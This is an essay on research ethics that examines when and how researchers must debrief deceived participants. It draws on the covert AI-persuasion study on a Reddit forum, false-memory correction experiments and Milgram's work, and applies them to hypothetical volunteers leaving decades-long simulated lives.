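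Ho (2025) reports that the researchers notified the forum's moderators as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, and that the moderators then alerted the forum's 3.8 million users. The moderators received the notice in March, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, and the users heard in late April. Someone who argued with an invented person in December and left the forum in January may still not know about the experiment.

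Telling the moderators was therefore a poor substitute for telling the users. An operator might make the same mistake by reporting fully to the independent institution that holds the consent record, or to the outside advocate, and considering its duty done. Both need to know, but the operator still owes disclosure to the person it deceived.

The dispute that followed also shows how much of Miller, Gluck and Wendler's account applies when nobody has consented. The moderators asked the university for a public apology, for disciplinary action and for the study not to be published. The researchers defended the work as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes a comment in which they acknowledged that some users might feel uncomfortable about the lack of prior consent, which falls short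 of an apology. Benham's claim that researchers seldom owe an apology is least convincing in a case like this, where the users had no relationship with the researchers to define more fully.

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes that the researchers did not adopt, and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. 404 Media reported that the researchers told the university they would not publish. In effect, this withdrew everyone's data at once, although no user had been offered the choice. The AI-written comments still became public, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed their persuasive tactics. That study suggests that rules built around individual consent may miss harm to a community, and that researchers may need to consult the community as well. A simulated town would have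 the same problem if its inhabitants learned that some of their neighbours had been working for the operator.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a covert persuasion experiment whose participants gave consent at the start and were told then that they might be exposed to persuasive information. Explaining such a study afterwards gives people the details of something they had accepted, whereas the Reddit users had to be told that there was a study at all. An entrant whose memories return is like the consenting participants, while a created inhabitant is like the Reddit users but cannot leave as they could.

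### When researchers may say nothing

Sommers and Miller would allow researchers to omit debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been involved. They present this standard as stricter than current practice.

One of Radford University's examples of deception shows that a study can meet one condition but not another. Researchers watch how people behave when they find a large amount of cash in a public place, without telling them that they are in a study. Debriefing the finders may be impracticable once they have walked off. But a reasonable person could well object to an unannounced test of their honesty, so under Sommers and Miller's rule the researchers should not run the study unless they can catch up with people and explain.

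A milder case is *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), in which researchers gave awards to Reddit users from accounts that declared this purpose in their profiles. They did not ask for consent, and they considered it unviable to message each user afterwards because people who scroll through so much content are unlikely to remember one award. They planned instead to post a description of the experiment on the site, with a list of the accounts. The deception does look innocuous, and few people would mind getting an award. The claim that messaging was unviable is weaker, because the researchers could apparently have sent the messages and their reason for not doing so was that the messages would mean little to the recipients.

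The operator of a simulated life can't claim that participants are hard to locate, because they are in its machine. As long as a participant survives the simulation, debriefing is practicable, so Sommers and Miller's first condition for omitting it is not met. The long study also fails the second condition, because thirty years of false belief is not innocuous.

Sommers and Miller do not accept researchers' other excuses for silence as sufficient, including theworry that subjects will talk and spoil the study for later participants. Athabasca University's *Principle H* discusses a study in which a "stranger" tried to entice children in a schoolyard. If the researchers had explained the trick to each child straight away, the first children could have warned the rest. By waiting, the researchers risked leaving a few of them anxious all morning. This concern can justify a delay until the last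 child has had a turn, but not permanent silence. An operator who can reliably erase memories can't use it to justify even a delay, because the next volunteer could read the last one's entire debriefing and would then forget it.

The other excuse for not debriefing people is that the truth would upset them. This has some merit, and Radford University accepts it. But under it, researchers would have to admit trivial lies but could conceal appalling ones, because those are more upsetting to learn about. If debriefing is partly meant to make investigators answer to the people they deceived, investigators shouldn't be the ones to decide that those people would be happier not knowing.

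Some evidence also suggests that the truth upsets people less than researchers fear. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* reports a randomized trial whose participants had not given informed consent. The researchers worried that debriefing might do harm by revealing an infringement of rights that participants would otherwise never have noticed, but they found no evidence that it did. They also cite earlier work by Fisher and Fyrberg on university students, about 70 percent of whom took a broadly utilitarian view of such infringements. The other 30 percent might be offended, but only a small share of them deeply. Many of Milgram's subjects later told interviewers that finding out what they could do to another person had been disturbing but also extremely valuable.

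None of these people learned that their wife had never been conscious. A reviewer should therefore assume that the truth about a simulated life could be devastating, however reassuring the online surveys are. This distress is foreseeable when the operator submits the proposal, so it is a reason to refuse the study or to make the operator pay for years of support afterwards. It can also justify waiting a few weeks to tell a person who is suicidal. If it could justify never telling people, an operator could avoid disclosure by making the simulation as painful to leave as possible.

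### If the old memories return

The visitor who wakes on Monday remembering both lives no longer believes it is 1810, so the operator doesn't need to correct the main false belief. The operator should still confirm that the simulation is over and disclose any departures from the plan and any interference during the weekend, such as steering a runaway horse away from the visitor. This might take ten minutes.

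The researchers have more to explain after the long study. When the engineer's memory returns, he will remember the plan as they described it thirty years ago. He may remember a list of which companions would be conscious, but by the end the village will include people whom no consent form mentioned. His memory of the plan also won't tell him what the operator did during the study. If the researchers sent the doctor who cured the schoolteacher's pneumonia, he can't know that unless they tell him.

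If the study included periodic reviews in which the participant was told the truth and asked whether to continue, the operator erased his memory of each one and should now give him the records. He may be glad to learn that he repeatedly chose to stay, but he may also find that he once asked for more time to think and was talked out of it.

The operator could have tampered with the memories it restored, so the volunteer should also see, without having to ask, the recording and signed terms that the independent institution has kept.

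Finally, standard 8.08 entitles participants to the results and conclusions of the research. Volunteers who have spent half their adult lives in a study have a stronger claim to these than people who spent an hour in one.

### If the memories do not return

Suppose the restoration fails, or the entrant agreed to lose the old memories for good. A man who lived as a village schoolteacher in the simulation wakes in a clinic in a country he has never heard of. He won't regain the old memories, so other people have to tell him that the village was artificial, that his childhood there never happened, and that somebody who had his brain before the simulation arranged all this.

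The operator can show him the recording of the engineer agreeing, which proves that the study had someone's permission, but he may reasonably answer that he doesn't know this person. If personal identity depends on psychological continuity, the operator has no good reply and therefore owes him everything on Miller, Gluck and Wendler's list, including the apology. If the memory loss was an accident, the duty to minimize harm in standard 8.08 also applies, and presumably includes continuing to look for a way to recover the memories.

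Once the study has ended, the operator has no scientific reason to keep deceiving the engineer, and 8.07(c) requires telling him the truth by the end of data collection at the latest. This holds even if the operator could find a real village that resembles the simulated one, get him a job at its school, and explain the gap with a story about a fire and a long stay in hospital. He might be quite happy there, but his happiness would be fragile, because someone from his earlier life, such as a sister, could recognize him.

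Alternatively, the person may regain the engineer's memories and lose those of the village. They are not deceived about anything important, since they remember signing and can see in the mirror that thirty years have passed. But they lack an account of those years, and they may not want all of it. Someone who has forgotten six years of mourning a daughter might prefer not to hear that she existed.

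Here the operator should offer the information and let the person decide how much to take. A refusal in the first week shouldn't be final. The researchers who ran the web-based debriefing trial would not assume that people who left the debriefing unread didn't care what had happened to them, and an operator shouldn't assume it either. It should keep the records for the rest of the person's life and tell the person clearly that they exist.

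### If the simulated self refuses them

The schoolteacher may learn the truth and not want the engineer's memories. He might dislike what he hears about the engineer, or fear that his love for his daughters will seem less important beside a second lifetime of memories. Yudkowsky tried to exclude characters who would not take the true memories back, using the second of his conditions in the 2001 thread that Hanson began. He thought an ordinary Buffy would fail both conditions. He could imagine a simulated version of himself passing both, but only if there were a really strong reason to "exist and hurt and be effectively annihilated at the end".

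That last phrase explains why somebody might refuse. Yudkowsky thought that a character who gives way to the original person ends, or comes close to ending, and he expected most characters to object. An operator who followed his condition would have to predict before the study whether this character would object. The prediction might be fairly good for a simulation that lasts a weekend. After thirty years of marriage and teaching, the schoolteacher may no longer have the personality that the operator designed to say yes.

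Telling him about the engineer is different from giving him the engineer's memories. He can refuse the memories and still be entitled to the facts. He has to hear the facts first, because he can't decide sensibly about the memories without knowing whose they are. If the operator restored the memories without first telling him the facts and asking him, the person who woke up afterwards could no longer say what the schoolteacher alone would have wanted.

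The case for overriding the schoolteacher's refusal has some weight. The engineer agreed to be away for only thirty years, and may have a brother or a grown child waiting outside. If personal identity depends on memory and character, the refusal permanently ends the engineer's existence. On that theory, restoring the engineer's memories would do less damage, because it would fuse the two people, which Parfit thought need not be as bad as death.

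But the schoolteacher is a competent adult refusing an operation on his brain. If he and the engineer are the same person, he has changed his mind, which even Dworkin would let a competent person do. If they are different people, the engineer's signature doesn't authorize anyone to operate on him. Under either theory, an operator may not restore the memories by force, though the theories differ on how much is lost if he refuses.

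The operator should therefore keep the engineer's memories and renew the offer to restore them at intervals. The schoolteacher might agree after meeting the engineer's family, or after a few years in a world where the engineer's knowledge would be useful. The operator should also warn entrants beforehand that they may not come back, a serious risk of the long study that is not mentioned in the phrase "your memories will be restored".

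### If the mind ends with the simulation

A created inhabitant may stop existing when the operator turns the machine off, in which case she can learn the truth only before then. The same is true of a simulated self if it is a different person from the entrant and the operator plans to delete its memories of the village.

An operator who chooses when to end a simulation can debrief the person beforehand, so the fact that the person no longer exists afterwards should not satisfy Sommers and Miller's first condition, that debriefing is impracticable. A researcher who lets subjects go home without debriefing them has no better excuse. Debriefing should count as impracticable only if something outside the operator's control, such as a sudden power failure, ended the simulation early.

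Telling the schoolteacher's wife before the simulation ends raises a problem that ordinary debriefing doesn't have. The subjects of a psychology experiment learn that the frightening thing was false, but she would learn that her world is artificial and will end on Thursday. In a village of 2,000 conscious people, the news would reach everyone by evening. Some would spend their last days in avoidable terror, and an operator who told no one could say with apparent sincerity that silence was kinder.

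Dying patients who would rather not know their prognosis can tell their doctors in advance. The wife can't ask the operator for silence because she doesn't know it exists. But the village doctor could learn about her wishes without revealing anything, by asking patients at ordinary appointments whether they would want to know about an untreatable fatal illness. If she firmly said no, the operator would have some evidence of what she would prefer. It would be weak evidence, because her husband and village would survive her death from an illness but not the end of the simulation.

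A more important flaw in the comparison with dying patients is that the doctor can't cure the illness, whereas the operator can leave the machine on. If the operator tells the inhabitants the truth, they can ask it to keep the machine running, and they would have an excellent reason to ask. This request may be what the operator most wants to avoid. The argument that silence spares people pointless fear assumes that their objections would change nothing, but the operator decides whether they do.

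A reviewer should ask why the inhabitants' lives have to end. If the simulation can continue after the study, or the inhabitants can move to another one, the operator can gradually tell them that they are simulated and let them decide how to live with that knowledge. If the operator will not pay for that, the operator is proposing to create conscious people, deceive them and then end their lives to save money, which is unacceptable however the disclosure is scheduled.

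### Whether an entrant can waive disclosure

Some entrants might ask never to learn the truth. A woman who has failed at everything she cared about might want a simulated year as a successful pianist on a long foreign tour, and want to go on believing afterwards that it happened. The operator would restore her other memories but not her memory of the agreement, and would not tell her the truth. Unlike the deception in an experiment, this one is for her own benefit, and it would be worth much less to her if she learned the truth.

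Um's account might allow her request, since she could waive her right to the truth about the tour only, as poker players do about each other's cards. But poker players know when the game is over, whereas she would still hold the false belief after the simulation and act on it, perhaps by leaving her job to look for work as a soloist. Other people would rely on it too, including anyone who hired her, and she can't waive their right to the truth. The operator would have to refuse, or at least make sure that the false memory was of something with few consequences.

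Allowing research volunteers to waive disclosure raises a further difficulty, because debriefing also requires researchers to account for their conduct. A volunteer who never learns that there was a study cannot complain that the operator broke the terms. Operators with something to hide would therefore value the waiver most. Operators would probably put one in every consent form, as they would with waivers of the right to withdraw.

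The entrant also signs before there is anything to disclose. The engineer might sincerely not care, when signing, what the researchers will do, while the schoolteacher might care a great deal that they let his daughter's illness run its course because it was interesting. If the schoolteacher is someone else, the engineer has no authority to give up the schoolteacher's claim to an explanation. If they are the same person, the engineer is still guessing about events that haven't happened yet.

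A narrower waiver is reasonable. An entrant can ask the operator not to volunteer certain details, such as which of their friends were conscious or how often they nearly left. The operator can respect this as long as the person knows that they were in a simulation, that it is over, and that they can ask for the details. Knowing this lets them change their mind later, which the woman who believes in her concert tour cannot do.

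## How to debrief a person leaving a simulated life

An operator that accepts it must tell the schoolteacher the truth still has to decide how. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) traces the word "debriefing" to the British military, which coined it for questioning Royal Air Force pilots returning from missions in the Second World War. American soldiers later used it for reviewing events together and discussing their reactions. Milgram brought it into psychology in 1964, when he answered critics of his obedience experiment by describing what he had done for his subjects afterwards.

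In 1976 David Holmes divided debriefing into two parts. *Dehoaxing* means making sure that people "do not leave the study with false beliefs" (William & Mary, *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*). *Desensitizing* means helping them deal with what they have learned about themselves. Milgram's subjects needed dehoaxing because they thought they had hurt someone. After learning that nobody had received a shock, they still knew they had been willing to give one, so they also needed desensitizing.

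The schoolteacher needs both on a much larger scale. He has false beliefs about his parents, his country and possibly his wife. He also has thirty years of his own conduct to think about. Suppose he once committed a crime and let a neighbour go to prison for it. If he learns that the neighbour was never conscious, he can stop worrying about the neighbour, but he still knows that he was willing to let someone else be punished in his place.

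Nobody has tested debriefing after years of simulated life. Researchers know little about how well it works even after an hour in a laboratory, and *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* calls the evidence "scant".

### A careful session after a short deception

The closest current practice is probably the debrief after the staged party in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*. Thirteen students spent about 20 minutes in a room with music, projected pictures and alcohol-free punch, while one actor pestered another until she walked out and he followed her. The researchers then took the students to separate rooms, so they couldn't discuss what had happened, and gave them a *funnelling debrief*, which starts with broad questions and narrows. An interviewer asked what the student thought of the event and what had been good and bad about it. If the student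 didn't mention the harassment, the interviewer asked whether they had noticed any awkward behaviour. The interviewer revealed the party's real purpose only after these questions.

The interviewer first asks what the person believes, because hearing the truth would change their answers. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* follows a similar order: gently probing for suspicions, gradually explaining the deception, then explaining what the study was really about.

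Even people who had suspicions need the full explanation. In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, a 2026 experiment, 38 people made decisions that they thought would earn money for others, including a stranger who did not exist. After the researchers explained the deception, five said they had been suspicious. They had often guessed that the stranger was invented, but not that the researchers would give the money to the subjects themselves. Similarly, a schoolteacher who says he always knew something was odd about the village may not have suspected that his wife was part of the simulation.

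After revealing the deception at the party, the interviewers explained why they had needed it and told the students their reactions were normal. The students decided whether the researchers could use their answers, then went back into the studio to meet the actors. Centenary College's *Debriefing guidelines* add that researchers should thank people, avoid jargon and tell them how to complain.

Mills (1976), in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception*, warns that debriefing can do harm unless researchers take great care. Some of the students at the party had enjoyed themselves and noticed nothing, or had noticed something and let it pass, and they felt guilty when they learned what they had been watching. Two were upset enough to talk to the psychologist or social worker on site, and said that it helped. The researchers emailed everyone three days later, but these two students,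 whom they had most reason to worry about, didn't reply, and nobody followed up.

### Whether false beliefs survive the truth

People can go on believing something after learning that the evidence for it was made up. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. They told students that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that these results had been assigned at random. The students' views of their own ability still reflected the false results. In the second experiment, other students who watched the session and overheard the explanation also kept their false impressions.

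People can keep believing a false result after a researcher withdraws it, probably because they start explaining the result as soon as they hear it. A student who is told she failed may remember other occasions when she misjudged something, and she still has those memories after the researcher withdraws the score. When Ross and colleagues also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, students generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves.

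In 2007 McFarland and colleagues tested another addition to the standard debriefing. They had told participants they were bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. The standard debriefing explained only that the score was false. A revised version, which also explained that the test itself measured nothing, worked better.

An operator should therefore admit that it rigged an event and explain how. Suppose the schoolteacher failed to become headmaster because the researchers wanted him to stay in the classroom, and he concluded that he was no leader. He needs to hear that no candidate in his position could have got the job. If his wife is also a volunteer, she should hear this too, because she may have spent twenty years thinking he was no leader.

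Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found that it also matters how specific the correction is. In their second experiment, 439 students watched a film of a theft and answered questions about it. Some questions falsely implied that the thief had stolen a camera, when it was a wallet, and that a woman's grey jacket was red. One group then got no debriefing. A second got a typical one, which said the questions had contained misinformation. A third got an enhanced one, which explained how memory errors occur and named the false detail about the camera, but not the one about the jacket. About eight days later, the researchers tested everyone again.

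| Students who still gave the false answer, out of those who had first accepted it | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera (named in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The typical debriefing did very little, and the general lesson about memory did almost nothing to correct memories of the detail that the researchers hadn't named. An operator therefore needs to tell the schoolteacher which memories are false, one by one, because telling him only that his childhood was artificial would probably do little.

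Suppose an operator gave someone 5,000 false memories. Discussing each one for two minutes would take about 167 hours, or five and a half months at an hour a day. The debriefer should therefore begin with memories that the person might act on. A man who falsely remembers learning to swim should find out before he goes near a lake, and one with an invented medical history should find out before he sees a doctor.

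### Remembering without believing

In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give up false memories of their own childhoods. For each of 123 participants, they used details from a relative, usually the mother, to invent a story about the participant getting lost in a shop at age five. They presented it alongside three true stories. After two interviews about all four stories, 17 people said they remembered getting lost, and another 64 believed it had happened without remembering it.

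The interviewer then explained that one of the stories was false and asked the participant to guess which. After revealing the answer, the interviewer said the research team had made the story up, so that nobody would blame their mother. The interviewer also explained the study's purpose and how memory can go wrong. Immediately afterwards, 13 people still remembered getting lost, but only eight believed it had happened. Three days later, six of the 101 who replied remembered it and eight believed it.

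Most of those who still had the memory no longer believed it. Psychologists call this a *nonbelieved memory*. Greenspan and Loftus quote someone from an earlier experiment who accepted that a childhood balloon ride had never happened but added, "I really still have images of the balloon." *Debriefing works*, which followed up with people a week after they read fake news stories, also found that most of the remaining false memories were nonbelieved.

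Debriefing can correct a belief even if it leaves the memory in place, and this may be the best result the schoolteacher can hope for. He may always be able to picture his father in the garden, but the debriefing has worked if he knows that the operator invented the scene.

The schoolteacher will be harder to convince than the people in this experiment, because the memories that survived their debriefing tended to be the richer ones, though even these were fairly faint. People who three days later still remembered getting lost had rated the memory about 4 out of 10 on average for features such as clarity and sound, compared with 2.7 for everyone else. A replacement psychology would have to include memories as vivid as real ones, and he will have thought about his for thirty years instead of a few weeks. One participant who still believed the false story attributed this to having "spent so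 much time talking about this memory".

Greene and colleagues also describe an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues that used much more suggestive interviews, after which 56 percent of people reported a false memory. Explaining how such memories arise reduced this to 23 percent. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still remembered the event or accepted that it had happened. Some of them may have been right, because the invented events were ordinary, such as getting lost, and their parents could have forgotten them. This is less of a problem for an operator, which has a list of the events it invented.

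### Whether distress survives the truth

A correct belief does not necessarily make people feel better. Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, studied 177 students in two experiments with Cyberball, an online game of catch. A computer program controlled the other two players. It shared the ball fairly with some students, but threw it to others twice and then ignored them for the rest of the four-minute game.

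The researchers gave some of the students a version of McFarland's revised debriefing before they rated their mood. They told these students that the other players did not exist and that chance had determined how the program treated them. Every student confirmed that they understood. Those the program had left out were still in a worse mood than those it had included, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, roughly the same gap as without a debriefing. In the second experiment, 52 students answered further questions later, half of them within about 11 hours. The game still bothered those who had been left out more than those who had been included.

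The experiments were small, so the debriefing may have helped slightly without the researchers detecting it. It was also only a text on a screen. But Miketta's thesis includes five studies of people who received insulting feedback about themselves, and debriefing did not undo the harm there either, though some of these studies tried a spoken one.

One explanation is that the distress never depended much on the false belief. Miketta and Friese mention research suggesting that Cyberball upsets people even when they know from the start that they are playing with a computer. The thesis also describes an experiment without deception, in which people watched disturbing film clips. Their stress symptoms fell sharply over the next 20 days but did not disappear completely.

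If four minutes of rejection by a program can hurt people who know it is a program, the schoolteacher is unlikely to stop grieving for his daughter when he learns that she was never conscious. A debriefer who treats his grief as a misunderstanding will probably make it worse. The schoolteacher needs the same kind of help that other bereaved people get, for the same length of time.

### What Milgram's subjects said afterwards

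Researchers who defend stressful deceptions often cite Milgram's subjects. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports an experiment in which 26 of 40 men went up to the highest shock on the generator. Milgram then arranged what he called a "friendly reconciliation" with the supposed victim.

The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Milgram had subjected people to stress, humiliation and loss of dignity. Part of the problem is that some of the men, who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of learning, found out that they would torture a stranger if a man in a laboratory coat told them to. Dehoaxing, or telling participants how they were deceived, can't remove this unwelcome self-knowledge, because it is true.

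Milgram replied with a questionnaire. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, 84 percent of participants said they were glad to have taken part and about 1 percent regretted it. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 44 percent were "very glad" and that 64 percent said it had not bothered them at all once it was over, which implies that it had bothered roughly a third of them at least slightly.

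These answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Milgram mailed the questionnaire with a report that explained and justified the deception. The Australian journalist Gina Perry later found that many subjects had left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake. The mailing that asked these subjects how they felt also told them that they had not hurt anyone. Relief could explain much of the gladness. People can also be glad they took part in something that harmed them, as many former soldiers are.

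Leavers' answers still deserve some weight. *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* reports a survey of 464 students who had been in psychology experiments. Those who had been deceived rated the experience more positively than those who had not. An operator should ask leavers how they feel at several times, and never in a letter in which it also defends itself.

The schoolteacher's self-knowledge is more complicated than that of Milgram's subjects, who had acted from their own characters. If the operator gave him a violent temper, he may reasonably blame it partly for his fights, so the debriefer should show him which of his traits were artificial. But he can't use this only to excuse himself, because the operator may also have given him the courage he is proud of. He has also had thirty years to control his temper or indulge it. A debriefer who tells him that none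 of it was really him would be guessing, and would also deny him credit for what he did well.

### Learning late about one's own life

People sometimes discover after many years that they were wrong about their own past. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper. He later learned that she had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack vividly.

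Adoption is a closer comparison, because the truth affects a person's most important relationships. In a survey published in 2019, Amanda Baden and colleagues asked 254 adult adoptees when they had learned they were adopted. Those who found out at age three or later reported more distress and lower life satisfaction than those who had always known or had learned earlier. The survey can't show that the delay caused the distress, because families that hide an adoption may also differ from others in many other ways.

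If the delay does cause distress, the finding is a reason against the long study, which depends on keeping the truth from someone for thirty years. It is less useful for deciding how to break the news. The schoolteacher loses far more than adoptees who learn the truth late, since they keep their memories and usually their home, and their adoptive parents really did raise them. But adoptees have often been deceived by the people they love most, while the schoolteacher was deceived mostly by strangers, unless some of his friends worked for the operator. Adoptees can also talk to others who have been through the same thing. The first person to leave a long simulation could not, so it would be kinder to have several volunteers leave at about the same time.

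### The first days outside

The schoolteacher needs the most help if he wakes without the engineer's memories. The operator should tell him the truth as soon as he is awake enough to follow it. It should not try to soften the change by waking him in a copy of his own bedroom and breaking the news over a week, because that would be a new deception, and he would have good reason to resent it. If he asks where he is, the operator should answer truthfully, even if briefly.

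The debriefer can begin by telling the person that he is safe, that he has not been physically or mentally ill, and that there is a lot to explain. The debriefer should then ask open questions about what he remembers and what he thinks has happened. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe in *The history of an idea* how people who receive misleading information after an event often report it as their own memory, so a careless question could give him another false memory.

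After that, the debriefer would normally explain the simulation, then the invented childhood, then the agreement, the engineer and the purpose of the research. The offer to restore the engineer's memories comes last. But he will probably ask about his wife and daughters within minutes, and the debriefer should answer then, even if the script covers families later.

A clinician who has studied his life in the simulation and does not work for the operator should tell him that it was simulated. The researchers should meet him later, since he may not want to spend his first afternoon with the people who watched him for thirty years.

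Independence also makes it easier to find out what he really thinks. Greenspan and Loftus describe Scoboria and Henkel's theory that people who are told one of their memories is false may give up the memory, defend it, reject what they were told, or say they agree just to stay on good terms with whoever told them. The schoolteacher depends on the clinic for his food, his bed and his only explanation of what is going on, so he has a strong reason to say he agrees. In the study of people who falsely remembered getting lost, a researcher who had not interviewed them asked the follow-up questions to reduce this kind of politeness, and the same should be done for him.

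He will also need written records, because nobody could take all this in at once. The most useful would be an index of his memories that marks which ones the operator invented and which he lived through in the simulation, with any interference noted for the latter. Telling him that his whole life was fake would be cruel and also false, because he really did spend thirty years teaching, even though the operator invented his childhood.

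If he accepts the engineer's memories, he will remember two childhoods at the same ages. People work out where a memory came from partly by how vivid it is and how well it fits with the rest of their past. This wouldn't help him much, because both childhoods would be vivid and each would fit with its own later life. At least at first, he would have to look things up to tell which life a memory came from.

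### The people he knew inside

What the debriefer should say about the schoolteacher's wife depends on who she was. If she was another volunteer, she is waking up too, and may now remember a husband outside. The two should have separate debriefers, and neither should learn the other's outside name or address unless the other agrees. They may decide to stay married or find that they can't bear to meet, so the operator shouldn't surprise them with a reunion.

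If a man leaves behind a wife who is a conscious created inhabitant, and the simulation is still running, they are still married, and the operator should help them stay in contact. She must also learn the truth, or her husband could talk to her only by deceiving her.

If his simulated wife was never conscious, he has lost someone who never existed. A debriefer should tell him this plainly, without suggesting that his love for her was also an illusion. He might want to go back to the village for a few hours, with his memory intact, to see the house again and say goodbye. The students at the party returned to the studio after the debriefing, and there seems to be no reason to refuse him something similar. But he should decide beforehand how long to stay, because it would be very hard to leave if she begged him not to.

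Meeting the actors helped the students understand that the harassment was staged. The schoolteacher may likewise want to meet anyone who worked for the operator while pretending to be his friend. Such a meeting can be pleasant after a 20-minute party, but after twenty years the friend would be confessing to a long deception and may need a debriefing as well. The schoolteacher should be free to refuse or postpone the meeting.

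The family need preparation too. The engineer's sister may expect her brother to come home as she knew him, but he may still think of himself as a village schoolteacher and treat her like a stranger, though politely. Someone should explain this to her beforehand and ask her not to quiz him about their childhood.

### Signs that the debriefing has failed

A reviewer should ask the operator how it will know if a debriefing has failed. The simplest check for false beliefs is to ask about memory and belief separately, as Greene and colleagues did. If the schoolteacher says he remembers his father but knows the man never existed, the debriefing has worked. If he says this but then spends a weekend searching the records for his father's grave, it probably has not. His behaviour is better evidence than his answers, since he may be telling the clinic what it wants to hear.

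Distrust is harder to judge. Greenspan and Loftus cite Holmes's warning that people who have just learned of one deception may think the debriefing is a setup for another. Kimmel and Smith (2000) note in *Deception in Marketing Research* that people who expect deception may be suspicious even of researchers who are honest and open with them. The schoolteacher has unusually good reason to be suspicious, because he has already lived in one artificial world that he took to be real, and nobody can prove to him that the clinic isn't another.

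A reviewer therefore shouldn't expect him to be certain. Some caution might even be useful. *Fool me twice* compared 630 people who had been in a fake news experiment six months earlier with 474 new recruits, and found that the earlier participants were less likely to form false memories of new fake stories. The reviewer should be alarmed by any sign that he is acting on the idea that the outside world is not real, for example by giving up food or stepping in front of a lorry to see whether he wakes up. Letting him travel and talk to people freely may reassure him more than any argument.

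It would be strange if he felt no grief, and grief alone is not a sign of failure. The debriefer should worry if he can't eat, sleep or talk to anyone after several months, or if he can think only about getting back into the village. An operator that offered to let him go back for good at this stage would be taking advantage of him, particularly if it still wanted data.

It is also normal for him to confuse the two sets of memories at first. He might call his sister by his wife's name, or reach for a light switch where it was in the simulated house. The confusion becomes serious if he keeps making decisions based on the simulated life, such as lending money to a man he trusts because of something that happened there.

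A single check would miss much of this. In Greene and colleagues' study, the number of people who still remembered getting lost fell by more than half in the three days after the debriefing, although not everyone replied. Grief can instead get worse once the first shock has passed. Independent checks should therefore be frequent at first and continue for years, and someone should visit if the person stops answering.

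The operator should also test its debriefing on shorter stays before anyone enters for thirty years. It could randomly assign volunteers who have spent a month in a simulation to receive either a general explanation or a full index to their memories, then compare the two groups a year later. If many people in either group were still badly distressed, the reviewer should refuse the long study. If everyone were well, that would be encouraging but far from conclusive, because a month is too short to form an attachment like a parent's to a daughter they have raised.
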